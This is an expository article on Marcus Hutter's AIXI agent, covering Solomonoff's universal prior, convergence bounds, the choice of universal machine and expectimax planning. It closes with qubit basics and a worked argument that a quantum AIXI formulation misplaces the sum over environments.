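# AIXI and its classical assumptions: universal induction, planning, and what a quantum version would have to change

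## What is AIXI, and what question does it answer?

AIXI (pronounced "ike-see") is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It answers the question of what the best possible agent would do in a world whose laws it does not know. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and "best" here means having the highest expected total reward over its lifetime. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI is a standard to measure agents against.

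Most of the difficulty comes from the agent's ignorance. Decision theory already covers an agent that knows the laws of its world, at least as probabilities. The agent works out the expected reward of every course of action and takes the best. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), treated this case first and remarked that there was nothing new in it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls it planning and keeps the name reinforcement learning for the harder case, in which the agent has to find out by trial and error what its world is like. Unlike a planner, a learner has to choose between collecting the rewards it has already found and trying something new, which may turn out better, worse, or impossible to undo.

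### The cycle of action and percept

An agent might operate a machine with two levers and a tray for coins. In cycle $t$ the agent performs an action $a_t$, which is 1 or 2 depending on the lever it pulls. The environment then returns a percept $e_t=(o_t,r_t)$, which consists of an observation and a reward. This machine has no display, so the observation is always blank and the reward is the number of coins in the tray. Observations and actions can be more complex. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a camera image as an observation and the movement of a limb as an action. Rewards may be sparse, such as +1 or −1 at the end of a chess game and 0 at every other moment.

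The history before cycle $t$ is the full record $h_{<t}=a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines a policy $\pi$ as a function from each history to the next action. An environment $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ to each percept, given the history and the current action.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment that fits the two levers well. Lever 1 always pays one coin. Lever 2 pays two coins, but each pull has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction for good before it pays. If an agent knows this and has a horizon of $m=3$ cycles, pulling lever 1 three times earns 3 coins, while pulling lever 2 three times earns $2\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18\right)=1.75$ coins on average. With a single cycle left, each lever is worth one coin on average, so the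 agent's choice depends on its horizon.

A second machine looks identical, but its lever 2 always pays two coins and never breaks anything. The best policy there earns 6 coins in three cycles. An agent that does not know which machine it has can find out only by pulling lever 2, which may permanently break the perilous machine.

Both machines are simple in one respect: their payouts ignore the past. A third might pay from lever 1 only after the agent has pulled lever 2 five times. Most work on reinforcement learning rules out such long memories with what Leike describes as the Markov assumption, that the next percept depends only on the last percept and action. AIXI makes no such assumption, which is why the whole history stands in the formula. The probability of a series of percepts is a product over cycles:

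$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i).$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs. An environment assigns probabilities only to percepts, because the agent chooses the actions. The environment must also be chronological, meaning that a percept never depends on later actions. Hutter's 2000 paper illustrates this with two computing machines that share a pair of tapes. The agent writes its action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and neither can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each machine also has a private working tape. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare the arrangement to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons from outside the game.

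The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, and $\nu$ for any candidate environment. AIXI is the optimal policy for $\xi$, a weighted mixture of all the candidates, which is how *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it.

### Programs, complexity and missing probability

The candidates are the environments that a program can generate, so the definition needs an exact notion of a program. Alan Turing supplied one in the 1930s. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, give an adding machine as an example. Its tape starts with two blocks of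 1s separated by a blank. The head moves right, fills the blank with a 1, continues to the end of the second block, erases the last 1 and halts, so 11 and 111 become 11111. Another of their machines writes a 1, moves right and repeats forever.

A universal Turing machine takes a description of any Turing machine, called a program, as input and behaves as that machine would. A function is computable if some program halts with the correct value for every input. According to the Church–Turing thesis, this definition covers everything one could reasonably regard as computation. There are well-defined questions that no program can answer. For example, Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt on that input.

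The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million 1s in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. For a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results. Switching to a different universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, because a program for one machine runs on another once a fixed translator is added to it. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. It is small for the perilous machine and large for a machine whose payouts follow a long random table.

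No program computes $K$ for every object. A search can run all short programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one that has printed the object so far, an estimate that can only fall towards the true value. But some shorter programs will still be running, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can determine whether one of them will eventually print the object and stop.

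Programs that never finish also explain an oddity in AIXI's probabilities, which is that they may add up to less than one. The machines in question are monotone machines, which read their input in one direction and cannot revise output they have already written. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) has such a machine take its input from coin tosses. Let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with the string $x$. After $x$ the machine may write a 0 or a 1, but it may also halt, or compute forever without writing another symbol. Hence

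$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\nu(x0)+\nu(x1),$$

with a gap equal to the probability that nothing follows. A function of this kind is a semimeasure. The perilous machine shows the same gap in an interactive setting: after a pull of lever 2 the only possible percept, two coins, has probability one half, and the other half belongs to no percept at all.

The class has to include programs whose probabilities add up to less than one because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Value Under Ignorance*, no algorithm can tell which programs have probabilities that add up to exactly one. The class consists of the lower semicomputable semimeasures, those that a program can approximate from below. For the machine fed with coin tosses, the program tries more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adds up the probability of those that have produced $x$ so far. The total rises towards $\nu(x)$, but there may never be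 a way to tell how much is still to come. The lecture notes also include the converse theorem, that every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine.

The meaning of the missing probability is less settled. On one reading, it is the literal chance that the interaction ends, or that the agent dies. On the other, it only reflects a hypothesis that has stopped making predictions, and the agent is ignorant of what follows. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. The choice of reading can reverse a decision. They discount rewards on the perilous machine by half with each cycle, so a coin won in cycle $t$ counts $2^{-t}$. AIXI's usual value function in effect gives the agent nothing after a stop, so pulling lever 1 forever is worth 1, against 2/3 for lever 2. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one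 removes the danger from the calculation, and lever 2 is then worth 2.

### From Solomonoff to the 2024 textbook

AIXI builds on two older theories, decision theory and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed a universal prior, a way to assign probabilities to the continuations of any sequence by weighing the programs that could have produced it. In 1965 Andrei Kolmogorov independently suggested the length of the shortest program as a measure of information. The output of Solomonoff's predictor does not affect the sequence it predicts.

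In his 2000 paper, Hutter let the universal prior take actions as inputs and substituted it for the unknown $\mu$ in the decision rule. He still called the agent AIξ and the reward "credit", and he named uncomputability as the model's major drawback. He was calling the agent AIXI by January 2003, when he wrote *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. In 2012, Hutter called AIXI the first sound and complete theory of a universal optimal agent, but later results on the choice of prior have weakened that claim. Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt published a textbook on the subject in 2024.

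AIXI is still used as a point of reference. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes it as the upper bound on the Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure of machine intelligence. This follows from their definitions, because AIXI is the agent that maximises average reward over a set of environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and the score is that same average.

### One qubit and an entangled pair

*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a quantum version of AIXI, called QAIXI, for two reasons. The first is that physics is quantum mechanical, while AIXI and its environments are classical. The second is that the known classical methods for simulating quantum systems generally need computational resources that grow exponentially with the system's size.

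The smallest quantum system is the qubit. A classical bit is either 0 or 1, whereas the state of a qubit is a combination

$$|\phi\rangle=\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle,\qquad |\alpha|^2+|\beta|^2=1,$$

where the amplitudes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are complex numbers. When both differ from zero, the qubit is in a superposition of $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. Measuring it yields a plain 0 or 1, and the Born rule gives the probabilities: $|\alpha|^2$ for 0 and $|\beta|^2$ for 1. The measurement also changes the state. After the result 0 the qubit is in the state $|0\rangle$, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were before, and a second measurement will give 0 again.

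A qubit differs from a coin hidden under a cup in how it responds to operations performed before it is measured. The Hadamard gate, a basic operation in quantum computing, turns $|0\rangle$ into $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and $|1\rangle$ into $(|0\rangle-|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. If the gate is applied once to $|0\rangle$, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a coin toss. If it is applied twice, the result is 0 with certainty, because the two routes to $|1\rangle$ have amplitudes $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, which cancel. A second toss of a fair coin never undoes the first in this way. If someone measures the qubit between the two gates, the amplitudes no longer cancel, and the final result is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent must therefore treat measuring a quantum system as an action, since it can change later results.

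Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of $|00\rangle$, $|01\rangle$, $|10\rangle$ and $|11\rangle$. Start from $|00\rangle$, apply a Hadamard gate to the first qubit, and then a controlled-not gate, which flips the second qubit whenever the first is 1. The result is

$$\frac{|00\rangle+|11\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

This pair is entangled, meaning that it can't be written as a product of one state for each qubit. In such a product, the amplitude of $|01\rangle$ is zero only if the first qubit has no $|0\rangle$ part or the second has no $|1\rangle$ part. The first case also removes $|00\rangle$ and the second removes $|11\rangle$, but the pair contains both. Measuring either qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two results always agree, so one result determines the other.

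Two sealed envelopes holding copies of the same random bit also agree, so agreement alone is not strange. If we apply a Hadamard gate to both qubits of the entangled pair before measuring, they still agree every time, because the amplitudes for $|01\rangle$ and $|10\rangle$ cancel. If a coin toss had instead decided whether to prepare the pair as $|00\rangle$ or $|11\rangle$, the qubits would agree only half the time after the same two gates.

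The number of amplitudes doubles with each qubit, so $n$ qubits need $2^n$ of them, and fifty qubits need about $10^{15}$. A classical computer that stores the full state therefore runs out of memory quickly as qubits are added. Shortcuts exist for special classes of quantum system, but nobody has found a classical method that can simulate every quantum system without exponentially growing time or memory.

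## How does Solomonoff induction predict in a world with unknown laws?

AIXI takes its forecasts from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is simpler because it leaves out actions. Symbols arrive one at a time, here 0s and 1s, and before each one the predictor gives a probability for it, based on the string so far. A source $\mu$ generates the symbols, and the predictor does not know its laws. The method starts from a prior $\xi$, a function that gives every finite string a probability, and it predicts by division. After the string $x$, the probability that the next symbol is $a$ is

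$$\xi(a\mid x)=\frac{\xi(xa)}{\xi(x)}.$$

The predictions therefore depend entirely on the prior.

### The universal prior in two forms

One definition feeds fair coin tosses to a universal monotone machine $U$ as its program. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$. A particular program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

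The star means that the output may continue after $x$. The sum runs over minimal programs, a term Hutter uses in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*. A minimal program consists of the bits the machine has read when it writes the last symbol of $x$. Longer programs that start with the same bits also print $x$, but the minimal program's term already accounts for them.

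The other definition is a weighted mixture over the class $\mathcal M$ of lower semicomputable semimeasures:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

The weights add up to at most one, provided that no program used to define $K$ is the beginning of another. Solomonoff's 1964 paper also contains a mixture over computable probability measures only. Around 1970 Leonid Levin widened the class to the semimeasures above, which a program can list. The mixture over these semimeasures is also in the class.

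The two forms agree up to a constant factor, meaning that there are positive numbers $c$ and $C$ such that $c\,\xi(x)\le M(x)\le C\,\xi(x)$ for every string $x$. This holds because a program for $U$ can be split into a first part that selects some machine and a second part that serves as that machine's input. Summing the probabilities of all the second parts gives the selected machine's semimeasure, and the length of the first part sets that semimeasure's weight. So $M$ is also a mixture, with slightly different weights. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states that the two constructions yield exactly the same class of priors when $U$ ranges over the universal machines and the weights range over the computable weight functions.

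Each program is deterministic once its bits are fixed, but Solomonoff induction can still model random sources. A short program can make the machine copy the rest of its input to the output, and since those remaining bits are coin tosses, the output is a sequence of fair coin tosses.

### Four ones in a row

Three hypotheses are enough to show the arithmetic. "All ones" has weight 1/4, "alternating, starting with one" has 1/8, and "fair coin" has 1/16, which are the weights they would have if their shortest programs were two, three and four bits long. Each entry in the table is the weight of a hypothesis multiplied by the probability it assigns to the data so far.

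| Data so far | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Sum $\xi$ | Probability of 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 7/16 | 13/14 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 13/32 | 17/26 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/64 | 17/64 | 33/34 |
| 111 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/128 | 33/128 | 65/66 |
| 1111 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/256 | 65/256 | 129/130 |
| 11111 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/512 | 129/512 | 257/258 |

The second 1 refutes "alternating", which drops to zero and stays there. "All ones" gives the data probability 1 throughout, while the fair coin loses half its value with every symbol. To get a prediction, divide the sum in the next row by the sum in the current one. After four ones this gives

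$$\xi(1\mid1111)=\frac{\tfrac14+\tfrac1{512}}{\tfrac14+\tfrac1{256}}=\frac{129/512}{65/256}=\frac{129}{130}.$$

Bayes' rule gives the same number. After four ones, "all ones" contributes 64/256 to the total of 65/256, so its updated weight is 64/65, and the coin has the remaining 1/65. The prediction is the weighted average $\tfrac{64}{65}\cdot1+\tfrac1{65}\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{129}{130}$.

If the fifth symbol is a 0 instead, only the coin hypothesis remains, and this small mixture assigns probability one half to a 1 at every later step. The full mixture also contains "four ones, then only zeros" and infinitely many other hypotheses, so it always includes other patterns that fit the data.

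Because "all ones forever" starts with positive weight, its probability in the table can rise to 64/65 after four symbols. Pierre-Simon Laplace's classical rule instead starts from a uniform density over all possible biases of a coin. After $n$ ones, it gives a further 1 the probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, but it gives $k$ further ones the probability $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$, which falls to zero as $k$ grows. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) points out that no amount of evidence can then raise the statement "all ravens are black" above probability zero.

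### Dominance and the bound on total error

No term of the mixture is negative, so deleting all terms but one can only lower the sum. For every $\nu$ in the class and every string $x$,

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

This property is dominance. In the table, $\xi(1111)$ is 65/256, just above the 64/256 that "all ones" contributes alone.

A bound on the total error follows in a few lines. Measure the error at step $t$ by the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the predicted ones,

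$$d_t=\sum_a \mu(a\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(a\mid x_{<t})},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the string before step $t$. It is zero if the prediction is exactly right. If a 1 is certain and the prediction is 129/130, it is $\ln(130/129)$, or about 0.008. Now add up the expected errors over $n$ steps, where $\mathbf E$ is the average over strings drawn from $\mu$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf E[d_t]=\mathbf E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right]=\mathbf E\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right]\le\ln 2^{K(\mu)}=K(\mu)\ln2.$$

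The first equality substitutes the definition of $d_t$. The second holds because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the step-by-step probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole string. (This assumes $\xi$ of the empty string is 1. If it is smaller, as in the table, the total error is smaller too.) The inequality follows from dominance, which keeps the ratio below $2^{K(\mu)}$ for every string. Since $n$ does not appear on the right, the bound holds for all time.

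If the source is "all ones", the total error of the three-hypothesis mixture is $\ln(7/4)$, about 0.56, and the bound is $2\ln2$, about 1.39. For a source whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, the bound is 693, so on average the error exceeds 0.1 on fewer than 7,000 steps, however long the sequence is. The predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

Good predictions also lead to good decisions. Suppose a forecaster acts on each prediction and loses at most one unit per step. Hutter shows that the square root of its expected total loss is at most $\sqrt{2K(\mu)\ln 2}$ larger than the square root of the expected total loss of a forecaster who knows $\mu$. For the 1,000-bit source, this difference is at most about 37. If the informed forecaster's expected loss is a million units, the other's is less than 8 percent higher.

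The derivation needs only a positive weight on the true source, not a preference for simple hypotheses. The predictions also converge with weights of $1/(i(i+1))$ for the $i$-th semimeasure on a list, which Wyeth and Hutter mention as one possible choice. Sterkenburg concludes that convergence comes from dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, adds. The weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ do affect the size of the bound, and Hutter shows that no other prior with a short program can improve on them by more than a constant. This makes them a good choice among priors, but it doesn't show that the world is likely to be simple.

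### No fixed rate for a single step

The bound limits the total error over all steps, so it doesn't guarantee that the next prediction will be accurate or that the error will shrink at every step. In the table, the probability of the correct symbol drops from 13/14 to 17/26 after the first 1, because "alternating" has fitted the data so far and now predicts a 0.

Rathmanner and Hutter note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that for computable sequences the error is below $1/t$ on all but a vanishing fraction of steps. After $n$ ones, the full universal prior assigns probability about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, to a 0 coming next. This is small for most $n$ but larger at the exceptions, where $n$ has a short description. The predicted chance that the sun fails to rise is therefore higher after $2^{20}$ sunrises than after a typical number of similar size.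 Hutter admits that this looks odd, and defends it with the example of the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. The sum of these probabilities over all $n$ is finite, so the peaks can't be both high and frequent.

The bound can also be far too high. Suppose the source repeats one image forever, and the image takes a million bits to describe. The total bound is then about 693,000, although seeing the image once is enough to predict the rest. A sharper result covers this case. Once the predictor has seen $x_{1:n}$, the expected future error is at most $[K(\mu\mid x_{1:n})+K(n)]\ln2$, up to a constant. Here $K(\mu\mid x_{1:n})$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ that may read the data as input. For the repeated image, that program is a short instruction to print the same image again. This result measures error by the Hellinger distance, which never exceeds the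 relative entropy.

### What the theory assumes about the source

The convergence bound's only assumption about the world is that $\mu$ is a computable probability measure, and hence in the class. The source may be random, as long as a program can compute its probabilities. It may run only once, its symbols may depend on the entire past, and its law may change at the billionth symbol. Hutter's 2007 paper explicitly avoids assuming independent samples, the Markov property or stationarity (statistics that stay the same over time).

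Solomonoff induction does not require locality either. A string might interleave the readings of two detectors on different continents. One hypothesis is that every random bit appears twice, once at each detector, and the program for this hypothesis is short however far apart the detectors are. The prior does not represent place or signals, so it does not penalise agreement between distant detectors.

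If the source is not computable, convergence is no longer certain, but a weaker guarantee remains. By dominance, the cumulative logarithmic loss of $\xi$ (the sum of $-\ln$ of the probabilities it gave to the symbols that occurred) exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant on every sequence. Sterkenburg derives this without assuming a true source. For example, if a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, Laplace's rule is a computable predictor that learns the bias, so $\xi$ learns it too.

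No computable predictor can have such a guarantee, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a symbol with probability at most one half. This sequence is computable, yet the predictor never converges on it. The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor, but only because no program can compute its predictions.

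### The choice of universal machine

Hutter wrote in 2012 that the problem of universal induction was essentially closed for sources that do not react to the predictor. The main objection to this view is that there are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own prior. The usual answer starts from the invariance theorem: for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

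$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every }x.$$

The constant comes from the interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with LISP and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. The theorem does not cover some universal machines. For example, a machine that reads its programs in unary, as a row of 1s, needs far more than a constant number of extra bits.

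For the priors, the additive constant becomes a factor, so an interpreter of 1,000 bits allows two priors to differ by a factor of up to about $2^{1000}$. The total error is affected much less because its bound depends on the logarithm of the prior. The bound rises by at most $c\ln2$, or 693 for $c = 1000$. This increase may be acceptable over a billion symbols, but the bound then guarantees nothing over a hundred.

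The choice of machine can greatly change the prediction after four ones. Suppose a second machine gives "all ones" a weight of only 1/64, gives 1/4 to "four ones, then only zeros", and leaves the coin at 1/16. After 1111 the sum is $\tfrac1{64}+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{256}=\tfrac{69}{256}$, and after 11111 it is $\tfrac1{64}+\tfrac1{512}=\tfrac9{512}$. The probability of a fifth 1 is therefore $3/46$, or about 7 percent, compared with more than 99 percent under the original weights. If the fifth symbol is a 1 anyway, it rules out "four ones, then only zeros", and the probability of a sixth 1 rises to $17/18$. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data correct bad weights, whereas an agent with a bad prior may never try the action that would correct it.

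Sterkenburg points out that the theorem depends on whether the machines or the string is chosen first. For any two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as the string gets longer. But if the string is fixed first, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes. People who have to predict from data they already hold are in this second situation.

Hutter replies that nobody starts with only four symbols. He suggests putting all existing scientific knowledge, encoded as a long string $y$, in front of the new data $x$ and predicting the continuation of $yx$. Because $yx$ is long, the choice among reasonable machines matters less. This is the strongest of the replies for actual predictions, but the theory doesn't define "reasonable", which has to exclude machines built to favour a particular answer.

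Another reply is that the disputed numbers are not predictions of the theory. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), a theory built on the universal prior predicts only what holds for every universal machine. It predicts that the probability of another 1 tends to 1 as a run of ones gets longer, but not the figure 129/130. This reply is consistent, but it leaves few predictions about any finite set of data.

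People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", a choice that people settle on because it stands out, and counts the interpreters for their preferred languages as part of their background knowledge. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that averaging over all machines leads back to the same class of priors, so averaging does not remove the need for such a choice. Any argument that one machine is more natural than the rest has to come from outside the theory, because the convergence theorem holds equally for all of them. Such arguments look to Sterkenburg like arguments for a particular inductive bias, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

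*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) identifies a further weakness in the appeal to long data. Defenders answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that priors from different machines converge as data accumulate, and the charge of uncomputability by saying that one can use a computable approximation. But different computable approximations do not always converge, so defenders cannot rely on both answers together. A computable predictor's starting assumptions therefore need a separate defence, even though the ideal predictor keeps its guarantee on any machine.

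## How does AIXI turn predictions into actions?

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, an agent affects what happens next, so it needs a separate forecast for each action it could take now or later. AIXI combines these forecasts using expectimax, a planning method that alternates between averaging over percepts and maximising over actions. AIXI takes the probability of each percept from a universal mixture.

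### Expectimax in a known environment

Suppose that the agent knows the true environment $\mu$ and that its lifetime ends after cycle $m$. Let $V_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest total reward it can expect from cycle $t$ onwards, given the history $h_{<t}$. After cycle $m$ there is nothing left to earn, so the value is zero. At every earlier point,

$$V_\mu(h_{<t})=\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\bigl[r_t+V_\mu(h_{<t}a_te_t)\bigr].$$

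The sum averages, over the possible percepts, the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. AIXI then takes the maximum over actions, choosing the one with the highest average.

For example, in the perilous machine, lever 1 always pays one coin, while lever 2 pays two coins half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. In the last cycle, each lever is worth 1 coin on average. With two cycles left, lever 1 is worth $1+1=2$ and lever 2 is worth $\tfrac12(2+1)=1.5$. With three left, lever 1 is worth $1+2=3$ and lever 2 is worth $\tfrac12(2+2)=2$. Over three cycles, the best policy is therefore to pull lever 1 twice and then either lever.

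If we substitute the formula into itself until the last cycle, we get the form that Hutter uses for explicit calculations:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\prod_{j=t}^{m}\mu(e_j\mid h_{<j}a_j).$$

The sums and maxima must alternate in chronological order. The maximum over $a_{t+1}$ stands to the right of the sum over $e_t$, so the agent can choose a different $a_{t+1}$ for each $e_t$. If all the maxima came first, the agent would have to fix its whole series of actions in advance, and if all the sums came first, it would choose each action knowing percepts that had not yet arrived. Hutter compares the scheme to minimax, which chess programs use to choose moves by assuming that the opponent will make the best reply, whereas expectimax averages over the possible percepts.

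The recursion is a version of the Bellman equation, the standard tool of sequential decision theory. Most applications define it over a manageable set of states that the agent visits repeatedly, but Hutter uses complete histories as states, so no state occurs twice. For an agent with a camera and a screen, he puts the number of possible action–percept pairs at $2^{65536}$ and the lifetime at $2^{32}$ cycles, so the agent can't try everything and remember what worked.

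Hutter also assumes finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite horizon, which guarantees that all the sums and maxima exist. Even so, with two actions and two percepts per cycle, the tree for a twenty-cycle plan has about $10^{12}$ branches.

### A universal mixture with actions as inputs

When the agent does not know $\mu$, Hutter replaces it with an extension of Solomonoff's prior that takes actions as inputs. The extended class $\mathcal M$ consists of the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, which satisfy

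$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\ \ge\ \sum_{e_{t+1}}\nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1})$$

for every choice of the next action $a_{t+1}$. The left side does not contain $a_{t+1}$, which is what makes $\nu$ chronological. The universal chronological mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

AIXI's predictor, like Solomonoff's prior, can also be written as a sum over programs. Wyeth and Hutter define this form in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* with a universal machine that reads only the first $t$ actions before it writes percept $t$. Each program $q$ that turns the actions $a_{1:t}$ into the percepts $e_{1:t}$ adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to the sum. The two forms agree up to a constant factor.

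The mixture learns by Bayes' rule. After the history $h_{<t}$, the weight of an environment is

$$w_\nu(h_{<t})=\frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})},$$

and the forecast $\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ is the average of $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ under these weights. Pulling a lever does not change the weights by itself. The payout does, because different environments gave it different probabilities.

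Dominance holds for every sequence of actions, so the convergence proof works as before. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in this proof. But the proof shows that predictions converge only along the history that actually happens. An agent that never pulls lever 2 may keep a wrong forecast for it forever, which is one reason the optimality theorems for AIXI are weaker than those for prediction.

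### The formula, from the inside out

With $\xi$ in the place of $\mu$, the planner becomes AIXI. Hutter writes it in one line:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

For one complete series of actions and percepts, the innermost sum adds the weights of all programs that would print exactly those percepts when given those actions. The series consists of the agent's actual history before cycle $t$ and one possible future from cycle $t$ to the last cycle. The agent learns because programs that contradict its actual history contribute nothing to the sum for any possible future. As in Solomonoff induction, the deterministic programs together can also represent random environments.

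The bracket multiplies this weight by the reward in the possible future. The rewards are part of the percepts, so the programs predict them along with the observations. AIXI has no separate description of its goal, so it must learn what earns reward the same way it learns everything else.

Next, the sum over $e_m$ averages over the last percept, and the maximum over $a_m$ picks the best last action for each possible history before it. The same two steps repeat for cycle $m-1$, then $m-2$, and so on until they reach the present cycle. The agent performs the best $a_t$, receives a real percept, and repeats the calculation with one more cycle of history.

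The formula does not divide by the probability of the past, because that probability is the same for every action and dividing by it would not change which action is chosen.

### Where the sum over environments belongs

In Hutter's formula, the sum over programs comes last, to the right of every maximum. The version of AIXI in Perrier's *Quantum AIXI* has the sum over environments near the front. So does the version that Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Quantum AGI*, use to contrast classical and quantum agents. Without discounting, both have the form

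$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{\nu}w_\nu(h_{<t})\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\prod_{j=t}^{m}\nu(e_j\mid h_{<j}a_j).$$

This defines a different agent. Every maximum after the first is now taken separately for each environment $\nu$, so the best $a_{t+1}$ can differ between two environments even if the history is the same in both. Only an agent that knew $\nu$ could choose this way, so the formula describes an agent that plans as if it will know the true environment after one step.

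For example, an agent might act for two cycles in one of two equally likely environments. Lever L gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and lever R does the reverse. A safe action gives 0.6 in both, so it doesn't reveal which environment the agent is in.

Pulling L has an expected payout of 0.5. The payout also reveals which environment AIXI is in, so AIXI can earn 1 in the second cycle by pulling the right lever, for an expected total of 1.5. Playing safe pays 0.6 but reveals nothing about the environment, so AIXI's best option in the second cycle is to play safe again, for a total of 1.2.

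The other agent works out a separate plan for each environment and averages the results. After pulling L it expects $1+1$ in the first environment and $0+1$ in the second, which averages to 1.5. After playing safe it expects $0.6+1$ in both, because each plan already includes pulling the right lever in the second cycle.

| First action | AIXI (sum inside the maxima) | Sum outside the later maxima |
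|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 |
| R | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 |
| Safe | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | (1.6 + 1.6)/2 = 1.6 |

AIXI pulls a lever, while the other agent chooses the safe action. In the second cycle, that agent still gives both environments equal weight, so it chooses the safe action again and ends with 1.2 instead of the 1.6 it expected.

A longer lifetime does not help it. With $n$ cycles left, it values pulling a lever at $n-0.5$ and the safe action at $n-0.4$, so it always postpones pulling a lever and never learns which lever gives the reward. Over 100 cycles it earns 60, while AIXI earns 99.5 on average.

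The maximum of a sum is never larger than the sum of the separate maxima, so the misplaced sum can overvalue an action but never undervalue it. In the example, it overvalues the safe action by 0.4 but values the levers correctly, because their payouts reveal the environment.

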